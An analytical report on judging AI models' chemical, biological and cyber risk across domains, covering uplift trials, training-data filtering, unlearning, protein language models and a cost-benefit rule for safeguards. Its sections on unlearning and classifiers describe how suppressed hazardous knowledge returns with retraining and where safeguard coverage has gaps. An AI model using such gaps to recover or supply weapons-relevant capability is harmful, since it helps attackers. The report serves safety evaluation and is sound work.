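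Some hands-on skills take much longer to learn than others. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak estimate that people can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it. They estimate weeks to months for following a whole procedure reliably and recognising common failures, months to years for adapting a procedure to local conditions, and years for diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented.

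Even if two hazards both require years of experience, a model may help much more with one than with the other, depending on whether the experience is mainly of judgement or of physical technique. Jia and colleagues note that experts could in principle put some of their judgement into words but often don't. A model may be able to pass on that part through conversation, whereas nobody can learn steady hands from text alone.

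None of these limits is permanent. If scarce materials become easy to get, knowledge becomes a more important barrier, and the same model becomes more dangerous even though its test scores have not changed. A developer who relies on scarce materials to limit a hazard needs to check from time to time that they are still scarce.

### A worked example of a bottleneck

A large improvement in skill can have almost no effect on the overall risk if there is a bottleneck, a step at which most attempts fail. In an example with invented numbers, hazards A and B each require four steps, all of which must succeed. Two steps, planning and troubleshooting, use the same skills for both hazards. Without a model, an attacker has a 0.4 chance of completing each of these two steps. A model raises both chances to 0.8 but does not help with the other two steps, which are specific to each hazard.

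| | Shared steps without the model | Shared steps with the model | Specific steps | Success without the model | Success with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard A | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 4% | 16% |
| Hazard B | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.5 and 0.02 | 0.16% | 0.64% |

The chance of overall success is the product of the chances for the four steps. Without the model, the chance for hazard A is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 4%. Hazard B is the same except that one step succeeds 2% of the time instead of 50%, so its overall chance is 0.16%.

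The model makes success four times as likely for both hazards, because it doubles the chance of completing each of the two shared steps. A developer who measured a fourfold uplift for A could therefore correctly predict the same uplift for B. But in 100 attempts, the model would add 12 successes for A and only about half a success for B. The bottleneck causes all of that difference, so no test of planning or troubleshooting could reveal it.

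Relative uplift can therefore carry over between hazards even when absolute risk does not. This matters when a developer states a threshold as a ratio. For example, the fivefold uplift that Anthropic used as a threshold for Claude Opus 4 would raise the chance of success from 4% to 20% for hazard A, but from 0.16% to 0.8% for hazard B.

Real test results show a similar pattern. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, access to language models raised novices' scores from 10.4% to 41.3% on a test about human pathogens, and from 16.7% to 77.8% on one biology programming task. Including the VCT result (5.1% to 27.7%), scores with models were 4.0 to 5.4 times the scores without them. The gains varied much more, at about 23, 31 and 61 percentage points. A developer who knew one of these results would therefore have had a better chance of guessing the ratio for another test than the gain. However,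 these are only three sets of results from a larger study, and the ratios may be less similar elsewhere.

#### When relative uplift does not carry over

Even the ratio carries over only if the people attempting each hazard lack the shared skills to the same degree. Suppose the people who attempt hazard B are mostly specialists, who can already complete each shared step 80% of the time. If the model raises that to 90%, they become only about 1.27 times as likely to succeed. A fourfold uplift among novices working on A would overstate how much the model helps these specialists.

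The ratio also changes if the model helps with a specific step. If it doubled the chance of getting through B's bottleneck, from 0.02 to 0.04, the total uplift for B would be eightfold, but a developer relying on the result for A would have predicted fourfold. B's overall chance of success would still be only 1.28%. But the chance of getting through a bottleneck starts so low that a model can multiply it many times over, and a model that raised B's to 0.5 would make B as easy as A.

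The example also assumes that an attacker gets only one try. An attacker with a 2% chance of getting through B's bottleneck on each try would have about a 64% chance of getting through at least once in 50 independent tries. That many tries may be realistic in cyberattack, where feedback is fast and failure often has minor consequences. It is much less realistic when each try uses up scarce materials or risks discovery. A step that is a severe bottleneck in one field may therefore be a minor obstacle in another, even if a single try is equally likely to fail in both.

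#### From success to harm

A hazard can be important even when attempts are unlikely to succeed. Suppose a model raises the chance of success with hazard A by 25 times as many percentage points as with hazard B, but a success with B would cause 25 times as much harm. If equally many people attempted each, the model would add the same expected harm in both cases. A developer could therefore reasonably worry more about biology than about chemistry even if the biological work were much harder to complete.

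Forecasters expect relative uplift to be smaller in the outside world than in the laboratory. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports their forecasts for a hypothetical future laboratory trial in which language models made novices five times as likely to succeed. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A plausible reason is that novices with AI help would account for only part of the danger, so a fivefold increase in that part would raise the total by less. The forecasts are informed guesses, but they show why real-world risk cannot be calculated simply by multiplying by the laboratory uplift.

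### Good plans and failed experiments

Two trials from 2025 show how much written competence and laboratory success can differ. In Anthropic's planning trial, Claude Opus 4 raised the average score for written plans from 25% to 63%, a 2.53-fold uplift. Hong and colleagues gave participants models of the same generation, including Opus 4, with the safety classifiers turned off. Only 4 of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without.

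Part of the difference comes from how plans are scored. A plan earns credit for each part its writer gets right, but an experiment can fail because of a single mistake. Anthropic reports that all participants in the planning trial made critical errors, including those with Opus 4. The company later added that people with its models made substantially fewer of them. A plan with one critical error instead of five would score much higher but would still fail.

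#### How much the laboratory trial can rule out

The laboratory trial could have missed a real benefit from the models. Hong and colleagues designed it on the assumption that about 19% of people without models and 40% of those with them would complete the core tasks. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success.

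After the trial ended, the researchers combined results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be a moderate reduction, no change or a large improvement. The top of that range is slightly above the 2.53 from the planning trial, so although the two figures measure different things, the laboratory evidence is too weak to prove that practical uplift was smaller.

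The models did seem to help people make progress. In a task that involved keeping cells healthy, 69% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, and they finished about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, a larger share of participants with models completed the step. Many of them then failed at a later step, as we would expect if the models helped with some steps but left a bottleneck in place.

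Even the researchers were partly wrong about which steps would be hardest. They expected keeping cells healthy to be hard, because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the participants without models managed it. Other tasks proved much harder than expected. If specialists can misjudge which step is hardest in a familiar procedure, a developer is likely to do worse in a field that nobody has tested.

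In an earlier pilot in 2024, Anthropic asked eight people to follow basic biology procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Everyone did well, so the company saw no sign of uplift, and it concluded that hands-on skill might be a smaller obstacle than many people believed. The pilot was too small and its procedures too simple to settle the question. Together with the larger trial, though, it suggests that difficulty depends heavily on the particular task, and that "laboratory skill" is too broad a category to support inferences from one hazard to another.

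#### Bad advice or unskilled hands

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and their colleagues at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND found that much of the advice participants received in the trial was not good. A lack of manual skill therefore does not fully explain the trial's result. One task they studied began with a choice of materials and method. Participants could make this choice entirely at a computer, so a language model should have been well suited to helping with it.

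Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials for the task. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones, and only 12 succeeded, so the practical work looked like a severe bottleneck. But many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues read laboratory notebooks and found that 27 people had used a wrong combination in their last attempt and another 4 had used the wrong method. That left only 29 with a plan that could have worked. The 12 successes are 41% of that group, about twice the rate the original count implied.

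If better advice had given all 60 people a workable plan, and they had succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who found the right plan may also have been more careful or more skilled in the laboratory. Still, a lack of correct information may explain a good part of the apparent shortage of manual skill.

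Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. If so, a trial with newer models might find a larger uplift. Such a trial would be needed to find out, because some participants who received better plans would reach the practical work for the first time and might fail there.

How people used the models also mattered. Hong and colleagues report that 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded an image, although images can help a model diagnose a practical problem. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that some techniques are easier to learn by watching than by reading. But participants who used the models more or uploaded more images did not do better in the cell task, so more use alone would probably not have been enough.

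#### What tests of biological risk leave out

Ho and Berg had criticised developers' biological tests on similar grounds in June 2025, before the laboratory trial began. They reviewed eight companies and found that the tests provided little evidence about physical laboratory skill and access to a suitable laboratory, two obstacles that sceptics consider important. Their criticism applied even to tests that sound practical. One common benchmark asks models to find errors that its designers have inserted into published procedures. A real attacker could look up the correct version, so it is unclear what skill the test measures.

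Ho and Berg also found it hard to judge the tests that companies had not made public. Developers have good reason to withhold dangerous details, but they thought this could not explain all the omissions, such as the range of possible scores in Anthropic's planning trial. If outsiders cannot tell what a biology test measures, they also cannot tell which of the measured skills might apply to chemistry.

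Despite these criticisms, they concluded that Anthropic had been largely justified in giving Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards. The tests made it plausible, but did not prove, that amateurs could make biological weapons with AI help, and better evidence would take time. This is a sound argument for precaution in the domain that developers had tested, but it offers less support for precaution elsewhere, because a developer needs some reason to think that the untested domain has no tighter bottleneck.

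The trial by Hong and colleagues has since provided evidence about physical skill, but not about access to a laboratory, because participants worked in a fully equipped one and did not have to obtain their own materials. They also completed the tasks separately rather than as parts of a single project. The results therefore cannot show how many novices would succeed at the whole process from the beginning.

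In other ways, the trial may have underestimated what a real attacker could do. Ho and Berg had warned that such studies might be too short, and that people with a real goal might be more determined than paid volunteers. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate, because newer models, better software and more experienced users could change the result.

#### Applying the laboratory results to other hazards

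One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), regards the trial as direct evidence about only one threat, a novice using AI to do laboratory work. He still thinks it offers useful insights into many other threats, partly because models' benchmark scores seem to be highly correlated across domains.

Correlated scores are a reason to expect a model that writes good biological plans to write good chemical ones too. They are a much weaker reason to expect the gap between plans and practical success to be the same across domains, because that gap depends on the task as well as the model. Cyberattacks have no laboratory stage, so the trial gives little reassurance about them. Chemistry has one, but its difficult steps may be different, so a novice who can keep cells healthy may not be able to scale up a chemical process.

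A similar trial with harmless chemistry would provide better evidence. The biology trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and METR considers the shortage of people who can run such studies a greater obstacle than the money. Once researchers have recruited participants, they can add another AI model fairly easily, but adding another field is harder because it would require new tasks, different equipment and people who can judge success in that field.

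## How uneven training breaks the inference

The correlations between domains come from models trained on broadly similar mixtures of text and tasks. But a developer can leave hazardous documents out of the training data, suppress knowledge that a model already has, train the model heavily in one field, or build a model for biology alone. Each of these can change a model's score in one domain while leaving its other scores roughly unchanged.

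### Leaving hazardous documents out

Language models gain most of their factual knowledge during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which they learn to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents. Data filtering removes chosen documents from that collection. Filtering experiments are a good test of cross-domain inference because researchers can train two models that differ only in whether those documents were included, then measure how far the loss of capability extends beyond the removed subject.

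O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). To find hazardous text, they used another language model to extract 6,178 specialist terms from papers related to the WMDP biology questions. Their strong filter discarded every document that contained at least two of these terms, which removed about 8% of the main collection and 9% of a smaller, more scientific collection used at the end of pretraining. The weak filter treated the main collection the same way, but in the smaller one it used a classifier to recheck the flagged documents and restored about half of them. Even the filter version that required the most computation added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

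| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP biology, without seeing the options together | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.0% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Guessing would score about 25% on both formats of the biology questions. Filtering therefore removed nearly all measurable knowledge in one format and roughly half in the other, while general scores barely changed.

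The multiple-choice row leaves out 405 questions, nearly a third of the test, that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. On the full test, always picking the longest answer would score 46%, more than the roughly 40% that the filtered models scored. A score well above 25% on WMDP is therefore weak evidence that a filtered model still knows the subject.

Hazardous knowledge of chemistry probably survived. The list of terms came from biology papers, so few chemistry documents would contain two of them, except where the fields overlap. The researchers also trained the classifier to treat papers on chemistry and cybersecurity as harmless. However, they did not test the models on hazardous chemistry. MMLU includes chemistry, but a 20-point fall in one subject would lower an equally weighted average by less than half a point. The models and the WMDP chemistry questions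 are public, so anyone could run the missing test, though models this small may know too little hazardous chemistry for it to show a fall.

Another experiment, at Anthropic, covered all four CBRN fields at once. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to score every document for harmful CBRN information, removed those above a cut-off, and trained pairs of models on filtered and unfiltered collections of equal size. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, removing a third of the model's original advantage over guessing. At the chosen cut-off, it caused no significant drop in performance on ordinary chemistry and biology, general knowledge, programming, prose or mathematics. Filtering too aggressively reduced performance most in ordinary chemistry and biology.

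The fall of 2.9 points is a combined figure, so hazardous knowledge may not have fallen in every field. If the questions were the biology and chemistry sections of WMDP in their usual sizes, about three-quarters of them would be on biology. A fall of 3.8 points in biology and none in chemistry would then produce the same result.

A filter's accuracy at recognising hazardous documents is also a poor guide to its effect on the trained model. Chen and colleagues found that the most accurate classifier on artificial examples was a large model that followed written instructions. But when they used such a model to recheck documents flagged by a classifier that needed less compute, the language model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on hazardous questions than one trained without filtering. They suspect that real documents differed too much from the artificial ones. A developer's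 statement that it filtered "CBRN content" therefore does not establish that its model knows less about any particular field.

### How far the loss spreads

Filtering might also damage the subjects closest to the one removed. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this by trying to remove medicine and keep biology. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in because their models were too small to have dangerous abilities. One filter dropped whole documents, and the other removed only individual words and phrases. With either filter, their largest models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. The second filter slightly lowered scores in biology and had no effect on other sciences or on subjects outside science.

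This experiment is the clearest evidence on neighbouring knowledge, and it suggests that the loss shrinks quickly as subjects become less related. Hazardous chemistry is probably less related to hazardous virology than biology is to medicine, so we should expect a biology filter to have very little effect on a model's knowledge of hazardous chemistry. The comparison is still indirect, because both subjects in the experiment were harmless and the largest models had only 1.8 billion parameters.

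The finer filter was also far more thorough. On medical text, the largest model with whole documents removed performed like an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computing power. With individual words removed, the fraction was less than one seven-thousandth. Much of the difference probably comes from scraps of medical text in documents about other things, which a document filter leaves in. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early language model that learned some basic French from short quotations in English documents. Two developers could therefore both say they had filtered the same subject and still produce models with very different capabilities in it.

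Neighbouring subjects can also carry some of the knowledge a developer wants to remove. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to remove biology from a small model trained on the English Wikipedia. One filter dropped only biology articles, while a stricter one also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. To measure how thoroughly each filter had removed biology, they then retrained the models on it. The model with the narrower filter needed 85 million tokens (short pieces of text) to reach normal performance, and the one with the stricter filter needed 92 million. The small difference suggests that the neighbouring articles contributed only a little biology.

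The stricter filter would lower a model's capability in both chemistry and biology, so a low biology score would be some evidence about its chemistry capability if the developer had chosen that filter, but not if it had chosen the narrower one.

### What a low biology score means after filtering

Suppose a model would score +1.5 in both biology and chemistry on the scale of the earlier invented example, where the correlation between domains is 0.8 and +1 marks the point of danger. Its developer filters only hazardous biology out of the training data, which lowers the biology score to −0.5. Someone applying the usual correlation to that score would expect −0.4 in chemistry and estimate about a 1% chance that the model is dangerous there. But the chemistry score is still +1.5, well over the threshold. The same calculation from the unfiltered biology score of +1.5 would have given a 63% chance.

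The correlation may be accurate for the models it was derived from, but the filtered model differs from them because its developer has changed only the biology-specific part of its score. A failed test was already weaker evidence about a neighbouring hazard than a passed one, and filtering makes a failed test weaker evidence still.

If a model still scores high in biology after the relevant documents were filtered out of its training data, either the filter missed some of them or the model is working from general skill. Both possibilities are reasons to worry about chemistry as well.

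O'Brien and colleagues also found direct evidence that filtering leaves shared skills in place. They wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and tested models with and without the relevant summary. Given the summary, even models trained on filtered data performed well. These models lacked the facts but could still read a technical passage and draw the right conclusion from it. A model that can do this with a biology paper can probably do it with a chemistry paper.

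This weakness may matter less than it seems for simple facts, because a person who can find the right paper for the model could also read it without the model's help. That argument is less convincing for planning and troubleshooting, where the hard part is applying what the paper contains.

Outsiders seldom know whether a low score reflects filtered training data or a weak model. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues noted that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content, but that none had explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. The training data description in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 mentions "deduplication and classification" among the filtering methods but does not list any subjects that the company removed. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether a biology score fairly represents the model's scientific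 ability.

### Suppressing knowledge after training

Unlearning is an attempt to remove knowledge from a model. In 2024, Li and colleagues published WMDP along with an unlearning method called RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). RMU trains a model further so that hazardous text produces scrambled internal signals, while harmless text produces much the same signals as before. It lowered scores on hazardous questions, and for a time it looked like a practical way to make a model safe in one domain.

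Researchers have since found that RMU hides knowledge more than it removes it. Rathi and Radford applied it to medical knowledge and compared the result with their filtered models. The RMU model at first seemed to have the least medical knowledge, but when they resumed training on medical text, it regained normal performance with a thirteenth of the text that the most thoroughly filtered model needed. This gap grew with model size. Shilov and colleagues found much the same for biology, where the RMU model needed 13 million tokens to recover and the filtered models needed at least 85 million.

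A newer technique, circuit breaking, also works by disrupting a model's internal response to hazardous text. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, it lowered multiple-choice scores on hazardous biology slightly more than filtering did, and stopped models from using hazardous information given in the prompt. But the suppressed knowledge soon returned when the researchers adapted the models for an unrelated purpose, while the filtered models still lacked it. Combining the two methods worked better than using either alone.

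What a low biology score implies therefore depends on how the developer trained the model. If the developer did nothing unusual, the model is probably weak in biology and may well be weak in chemistry too. If the developer filtered the training data, the model lacks the biological knowledge but could be strong in chemistry. If the developer relied on unlearning alone, the model may not be weak in biology, because it could still have most of the knowledge.

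Some recent methods suppress a subject during pretraining instead of before or after it. Shilov and colleagues confined knowledge of biology to a small, designated part of the model and deleted that part at the end. Their method handled mislabeled documents better than filtering did, but needed about 6% more computing to reach the same general knowledge. *DETER* (2026) describes an attempt to use the hazardous documents during pretraining to make the finished model harder to train in that subject later.

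A developer that uses the first of these methods, deleting part of a model, can keep a copy of the complete one, perhaps for trusted customers. Two versions with the same name and the same general scores could then have very different biology scores, so a result is useful for cross-domain inference only if the developer says which version it tested.

### Heavy training in one field

Developers can also raise a model's capability in one domain. After pretraining, they commonly use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a judge scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This is easiest where scoring is quick and reliable, as it is for programming but not for laboratory work. A developer could therefore spend months improving a model's programming without giving it comparable practice in laboratory science.

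How much of the gain carries over to another domain depends on what that domain requires. Cyberattacks rely heavily on programming, so cyber ability should improve a great deal. Troubleshooting a chemical process might benefit from more careful reasoning, but not from knowing more about software. This kind of training would therefore raise a model's cyber score more than its chemistry ability, and anyone who inferred its chemistry ability from its cyber score would overestimate it.

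Anthropic attributes Opus 5's cyber skill to general gains in capability, not to special training. If that is right, a developer cannot keep a hazardous capability low simply by leaving it out of the training plan. This seems hard to reconcile with the filtering experiments, in which leaving a subject out did keep the model's capability in it low.

The two findings are compatible if they concern different kinds of ability. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on precise scientific knowledge because a model can learn it only from a small share of its training documents. They contrast this with tendencies such as producing offensive text, which require no special knowledge and are not reliably prevented by filtering. Broad skills such as programming, planning and finding errors also come from many sources, and a developer could hardly remove them without ruining the model. A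 hazard that depends on rare facts can therefore lag well behind a model's general ability, while one that depends on widely useful skills will tend to grow with it. In Epoch AI's terms, the contingent world may describe facts better, while the deep world may describe skills better.

Most real hazards require both factual knowledge and troubleshooting skill. A training-data filter might leave a model unable to recall an important fact about a chemical process but still able to work out why an experiment failed. The model would then look much safer on a test of knowledge but might look almost no safer on a test of troubleshooting.

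### Models built for biology

A specialised biological model breaks the inference more completely, because it may have no score on the usual tests. A protein language model learns from the sequences of amino acids that make up proteins, much as a chatbot learns from sentences. It cannot answer WMDP questions or write a plan, but it may be very good at predicting how a small change will affect a protein. That ability is useful for designing medicines and could also help someone design something harmful. A screen based on general ability would miss such a model. Developers usually release these models openly, and the models are small enough for other people to retrain.

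Some developers filter the training data for these models too. The data for the public versions of the well-known Evo 2 and ESM3 excluded large groups of viruses. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, measured the effect of such filtering. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on data with and without viral proteins. In one test, they used the models to rank mutations by predicted effect and compared the rankings with laboratory measurements.

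In the largest model, removing the viral proteins lowered the average rank correlation by 0.124 across 31 sets of measurements on viral proteins, but performance hardly changed across 186 sets on other proteins. This happened even though the two groups of proteins obey the same chemistry and the same model makes both kinds of prediction.

The experiment also gives an unusually direct measure of how much skill carries over. From the smallest model size to the largest, the unfiltered models' correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196. The models that had never trained on a viral protein gained 0.071, so about 36% of the improvement (95% interval, 13% to 60%) came from learning about other proteins. Some of those other proteins were close relatives of viral ones, so the share might be smaller between fields with less in common.

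The loss varied widely among viruses, which the average doesn't show. In the largest model, one family accounted for most of the loss, with a fall of 0.342, while the falls for two others were less than 0.02 each. The unfiltered models had been best at modelling that first family, and Maiwald and colleagues found more generally that filtering did the most damage where a model had been strongest. A developer who tested the filter only on that family would think it highly effective, but would think it useless after testing only on either of the other two. Inference from one hazard to another can therefore fail even between two families of viruses.

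The researchers then trained some of the filtered models on the missing proteins. Performance on viral proteins returned at modest cost, while performance on other proteins worsened slightly. The loss was less than a tenth of the gain, but it shows that intensive training can raise one score while lowering related ones. If anyone can download and retrain a model, a low score applies only to the version tested.

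General models are also starting to do this kind of work. Anthropic tests how well its models predict the effects of changes to a harmless virus's outer shell, and compares them with ESM-2, the design on which Maiwald and colleagues based their models. Opus 5 made better predictions by reasoning alone than a simple application of ESM-2 did. In another version of the test, the Claude model could run ESM-2 itself and try to improve on its predictions. Judging the risk from an assistant that can run specialised models requires testing them together, since neither model's own score shows what the combination can do.

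### Equal scores and unequal ability in Opus 5 and Mythos 5

The gap in capability between two models can differ from one domain to another even when the same company built both, as with the current Claude models Opus 5 and Mythos 5. On the automated biology tests, Opus 5 was level with Mythos 5 or slightly ahead, scoring 59% on VCT to Mythos 5's 56%. In the RNA test, Opus 5's typical design was better and its results varied less between attempts. In the virus-shell test, both models identified some of the data as potentially misleading, but Opus 5 corrected for this more consistently.

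Someone who knew only these results would expect the models to be about equally capable elsewhere. That would have been right for AI research, where Anthropic judged them comparable, but wrong for cyberattack. Opus 5 was better than its predecessor at finding software flaws but remained "substantially behind" Mythos 5 at turning them into working attacks, so a biology score would have overstated its ability in the more dangerous of the two skills.

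The models also performed differently within biology on a longer task. In an extended version of the RNA test, each model received reports and scores from eight earlier attempts, along with 24 hours of computing time instead of two. Opus 5 now did slightly worse than Mythos 5 on all but one measure. It was better at solving the problem from scratch but apparently worse at building on previous work.

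The difference was much larger in the 24-hour protein-design project, which Mythos 5 completed and Opus 5 twice failed to finish. Anthropic had asked for proteins that would attach to one muscle-regulating protein but not to another that was almost identical. In one run, Opus 5 stopped trying to distinguish the two, and in the other it produced no output for the last eight hours.

Mythos 5 had one run and Opus 5 had two, so luck could have played a large part. If the models were equally good and exactly one of the three runs succeeded, the chance that it was the Mythos 5 run would be one in three. The project also used an early version of Opus 5, with a different effort setting in each run, whereas the scores on the automated tests are the best that any version achieved. The released model might have done better on the project.

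Evidence beyond the three runs makes it more likely that the difference is real. Anthropic reports that the excessive checking that held Opus 5 back in both runs also made it run out of time on other tasks. The extended RNA test, with eight attempts per model, also supports a real difference. Opus 5 was probably worse at long, open-ended biological projects, but three runs are too few to show by how much.

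Task length might also explain the cyber result. Turning a flaw into a working attack usually takes more steps than finding it, so the apparent gap between biology and cyberattack could partly reflect a difference in task length. That explanation is incomplete, because the two models were comparable at AI research, which also involves long tasks.

Anthropic describes Opus 5 as excelling at well-defined tasks with verifiable results. Heavy reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers might produce both this profile and the excessive checking, though these observations cannot establish the cause. If such training is the cause, short tests with automatic scoring would overstate the ability of any model trained this way, because they resemble its training tasks. Running the protein project several more times with the released version of Opus 5 would show whether the weakness is real,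 and giving both models an equally long project in harmless chemistry would show whether it extends beyond biology.

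## Deciding when to protect an untested domain

A developer rarely knows whether a model is dangerous in an untested domain, but still has to decide whether to protect that domain. It can extend its safeguards based on an inference from the model's capability in another domain, or wait for a test. The choice depends on how likely the danger is, how much harm the safeguards would prevent, and how much they would hinder legitimate work.

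### What triggers a safeguard and what it covers

Anthropic first applied its stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The threshold covered all CBRN weapons, although the test results behind the decision were mainly biological. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic had decided to apply these protections to its next top model before it knew whether that model would need them. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was well below the threshold but had improved on biological proxy tests, so Anthropic expected a later model to come close. It wanted to have the safeguards ready by then and to improve them through use.

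Anthropic therefore acted because of a trend and because it could not rule out danger, without proof that Opus 4 was dangerous. It also said that it might return to its ordinary protections if further testing showed that they were enough. A reversible precaution is easier to justify, because a mistaken one burdens users only until better evidence arrives.

The threshold was named after four kinds of weapon, but the safeguard classifiers at first covered only biological weapons. These classifiers, separate models that detect and block hazardous requests or answers, were the central part of ASL-3. Anthropic disclosed the limit in a footnote and said it was considering extending them to some other CBRN threats.

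This gap follows partly from how developers build classifiers. Anthropic writes descriptions of prohibited uses, clearly acceptable uses, and uses that may be acceptable but are relevant to a threat. It then generates artificial examples of each kind and trains the classifier on them. Developers train a classifier to recognise the uses they have described, so its coverage is much less likely to carry over from biology to chemistry than a language model's planning skill, which can do so without anyone intending it.

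In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic acknowledged that its protection was weaker against approaches to CBRN weapons that it considered less likely and had not concentrated on. The company interprets its own standard as requiring significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm, not on every path.

Anthropic had applied a standard that included chemistry because of results from biology, and in the same document it used results from chemistry to support a safeguard for biology. Part of its evidence that its classifiers were hard to get around came from earlier versions trained on chemical weapons. This evidence was relevant because Anthropic had built the deployed classifiers by a similar method, but the company warned that the earlier results did not guarantee the same robustness.

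Other safeguards reach further than classifiers do:

| Anthropic's safeguard | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Usage policy | All CBRN weapons and cyberattack |
| Training the model to refuse | Harmful requests in general, including those about chemical and biological weapons |
| Classifiers on Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Biological weapons |
| Classifiers on Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Biological weapons, some chemical weapons content and harmful cyber activity |
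| Protecting the model's parameters from theft | Every domain |

Protection against theft also covers untested domains, because a thief who cannot copy the model cannot misuse it in any domain. A developer that is unsure which hazards a model can help with gains more from this kind of safeguard than from another classifier for a domain it already understands.

For Opus 5, Anthropic monitors for chemical risks but blocks only "high-priority non-dual-use" chemical weapons content, meaning content without an ordinary legitimate use. Monitoring can reveal misuse but does not stop the model from answering, so its value depends on whether someone acts on what it finds. In February 2026, Anthropic said it had put less emphasis on its offline monitoring, which checks conversations after they happen, because the results had not been useful enough to act on. Anthropic does not explain in the Opus 5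 card how the chemical monitoring works, so outsiders cannot judge how much protection it adds.

OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as having High capability in biology and chemistry, although it lacked definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI has one category for both fields, so uncertainty about biology was enough to give chemistry a High rating too.

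The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, also treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk as a single risk. Developers who sign the code's safety chapter must assess this risk for their most capable models, using model evaluations among other evidence, and keep it at a level they can justify as acceptable. They must also leave a safety margin for the limits of their assessments. Because the code does not prescribe a separate test for each of the four fields, it seems to let developers infer risk in one field from capability in another, provided that they allow for the added uncertainty.

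### A rule for deciding

A simple rule compares the harm that a safeguard would be expected to prevent with its cost. Let *p* be the chance that the model is over the danger threshold in the untested domain, which a developer can estimate from correlations between domains. Let *H* be the harm that the safeguard would prevent if the model is over the threshold, and *c* the safeguard's cost to legitimate users. The developer should protect the domain if:

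*p* × *H* > *c*

If *H* is 100 and *c* is 10, in the same invented units, the developer should protect the domain whenever *p* is above 0.10. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.8, a model that scored +1.5 in the tested domain had a 0.63 chance of being dangerous in the other one. The expected harm is 63, far more than *c*, so the developer should protect the domain without waiting for a test. A model with an average score had a 0.05 chance, which gives an expected harm of 5, so the safeguard is not worthwhile.

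The rule also shows how much a test is worth. Without one, the developer chooses the cheaper option, and its expected loss is the smaller of *c* and *p* × *H*. A perfect test would let it protect the domain only when the model is dangerous, at an average cost of *p* × *c*. The value of the test is the difference:

min(*c*, *p* × *H*) − *p* × *c*

Real tests make mistakes, so the last column of the table shows the value of a test that misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones.

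| Chance of danger, *p* | Best choice without a test | Value of a perfect test | Value of an imperfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Leave unprotected | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.05 | Leave unprotected | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| 0.10 | Either | 9.0 | 6.3 |
| 0.63 | Protect | 3.7 | 0 |

Testing is most valuable at *p* = 0.10, where the decision is closest. At 0.63 and 0.01, the imperfect test is worth nothing because no result would change the decision. At 0.63, a negative result would lower the chance of danger only to about 0.27, and the developer should still protect the domain. At 0.01, a positive result would raise the chance only to about 0.07, which is still too low to justify the safeguard.

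A developer with several untested domains may therefore do better to protect the one it considers most likely to be dangerous without testing it first, and spend its testing budget on a domain where it is unsure whether to add protections. The values in the table leave out the cost of testing. If a test cost 5 units, the imperfect test would be worth running only at *p* = 0.10.

#### Where the rule is hard to apply

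*H* is usually harder to estimate than *p*. It depends on how many people would attempt an attack, what other obstacles they would face and how well the safeguard works. A developer can't learn any of these from the model's scores. If *H* were 1,000 instead of 100, the developer should protect the domain at any chance above 1%. Two developers could therefore agree about a model's probable skill in chemistry but disagree about whether to block chemical requests, because they estimate *H* differently.

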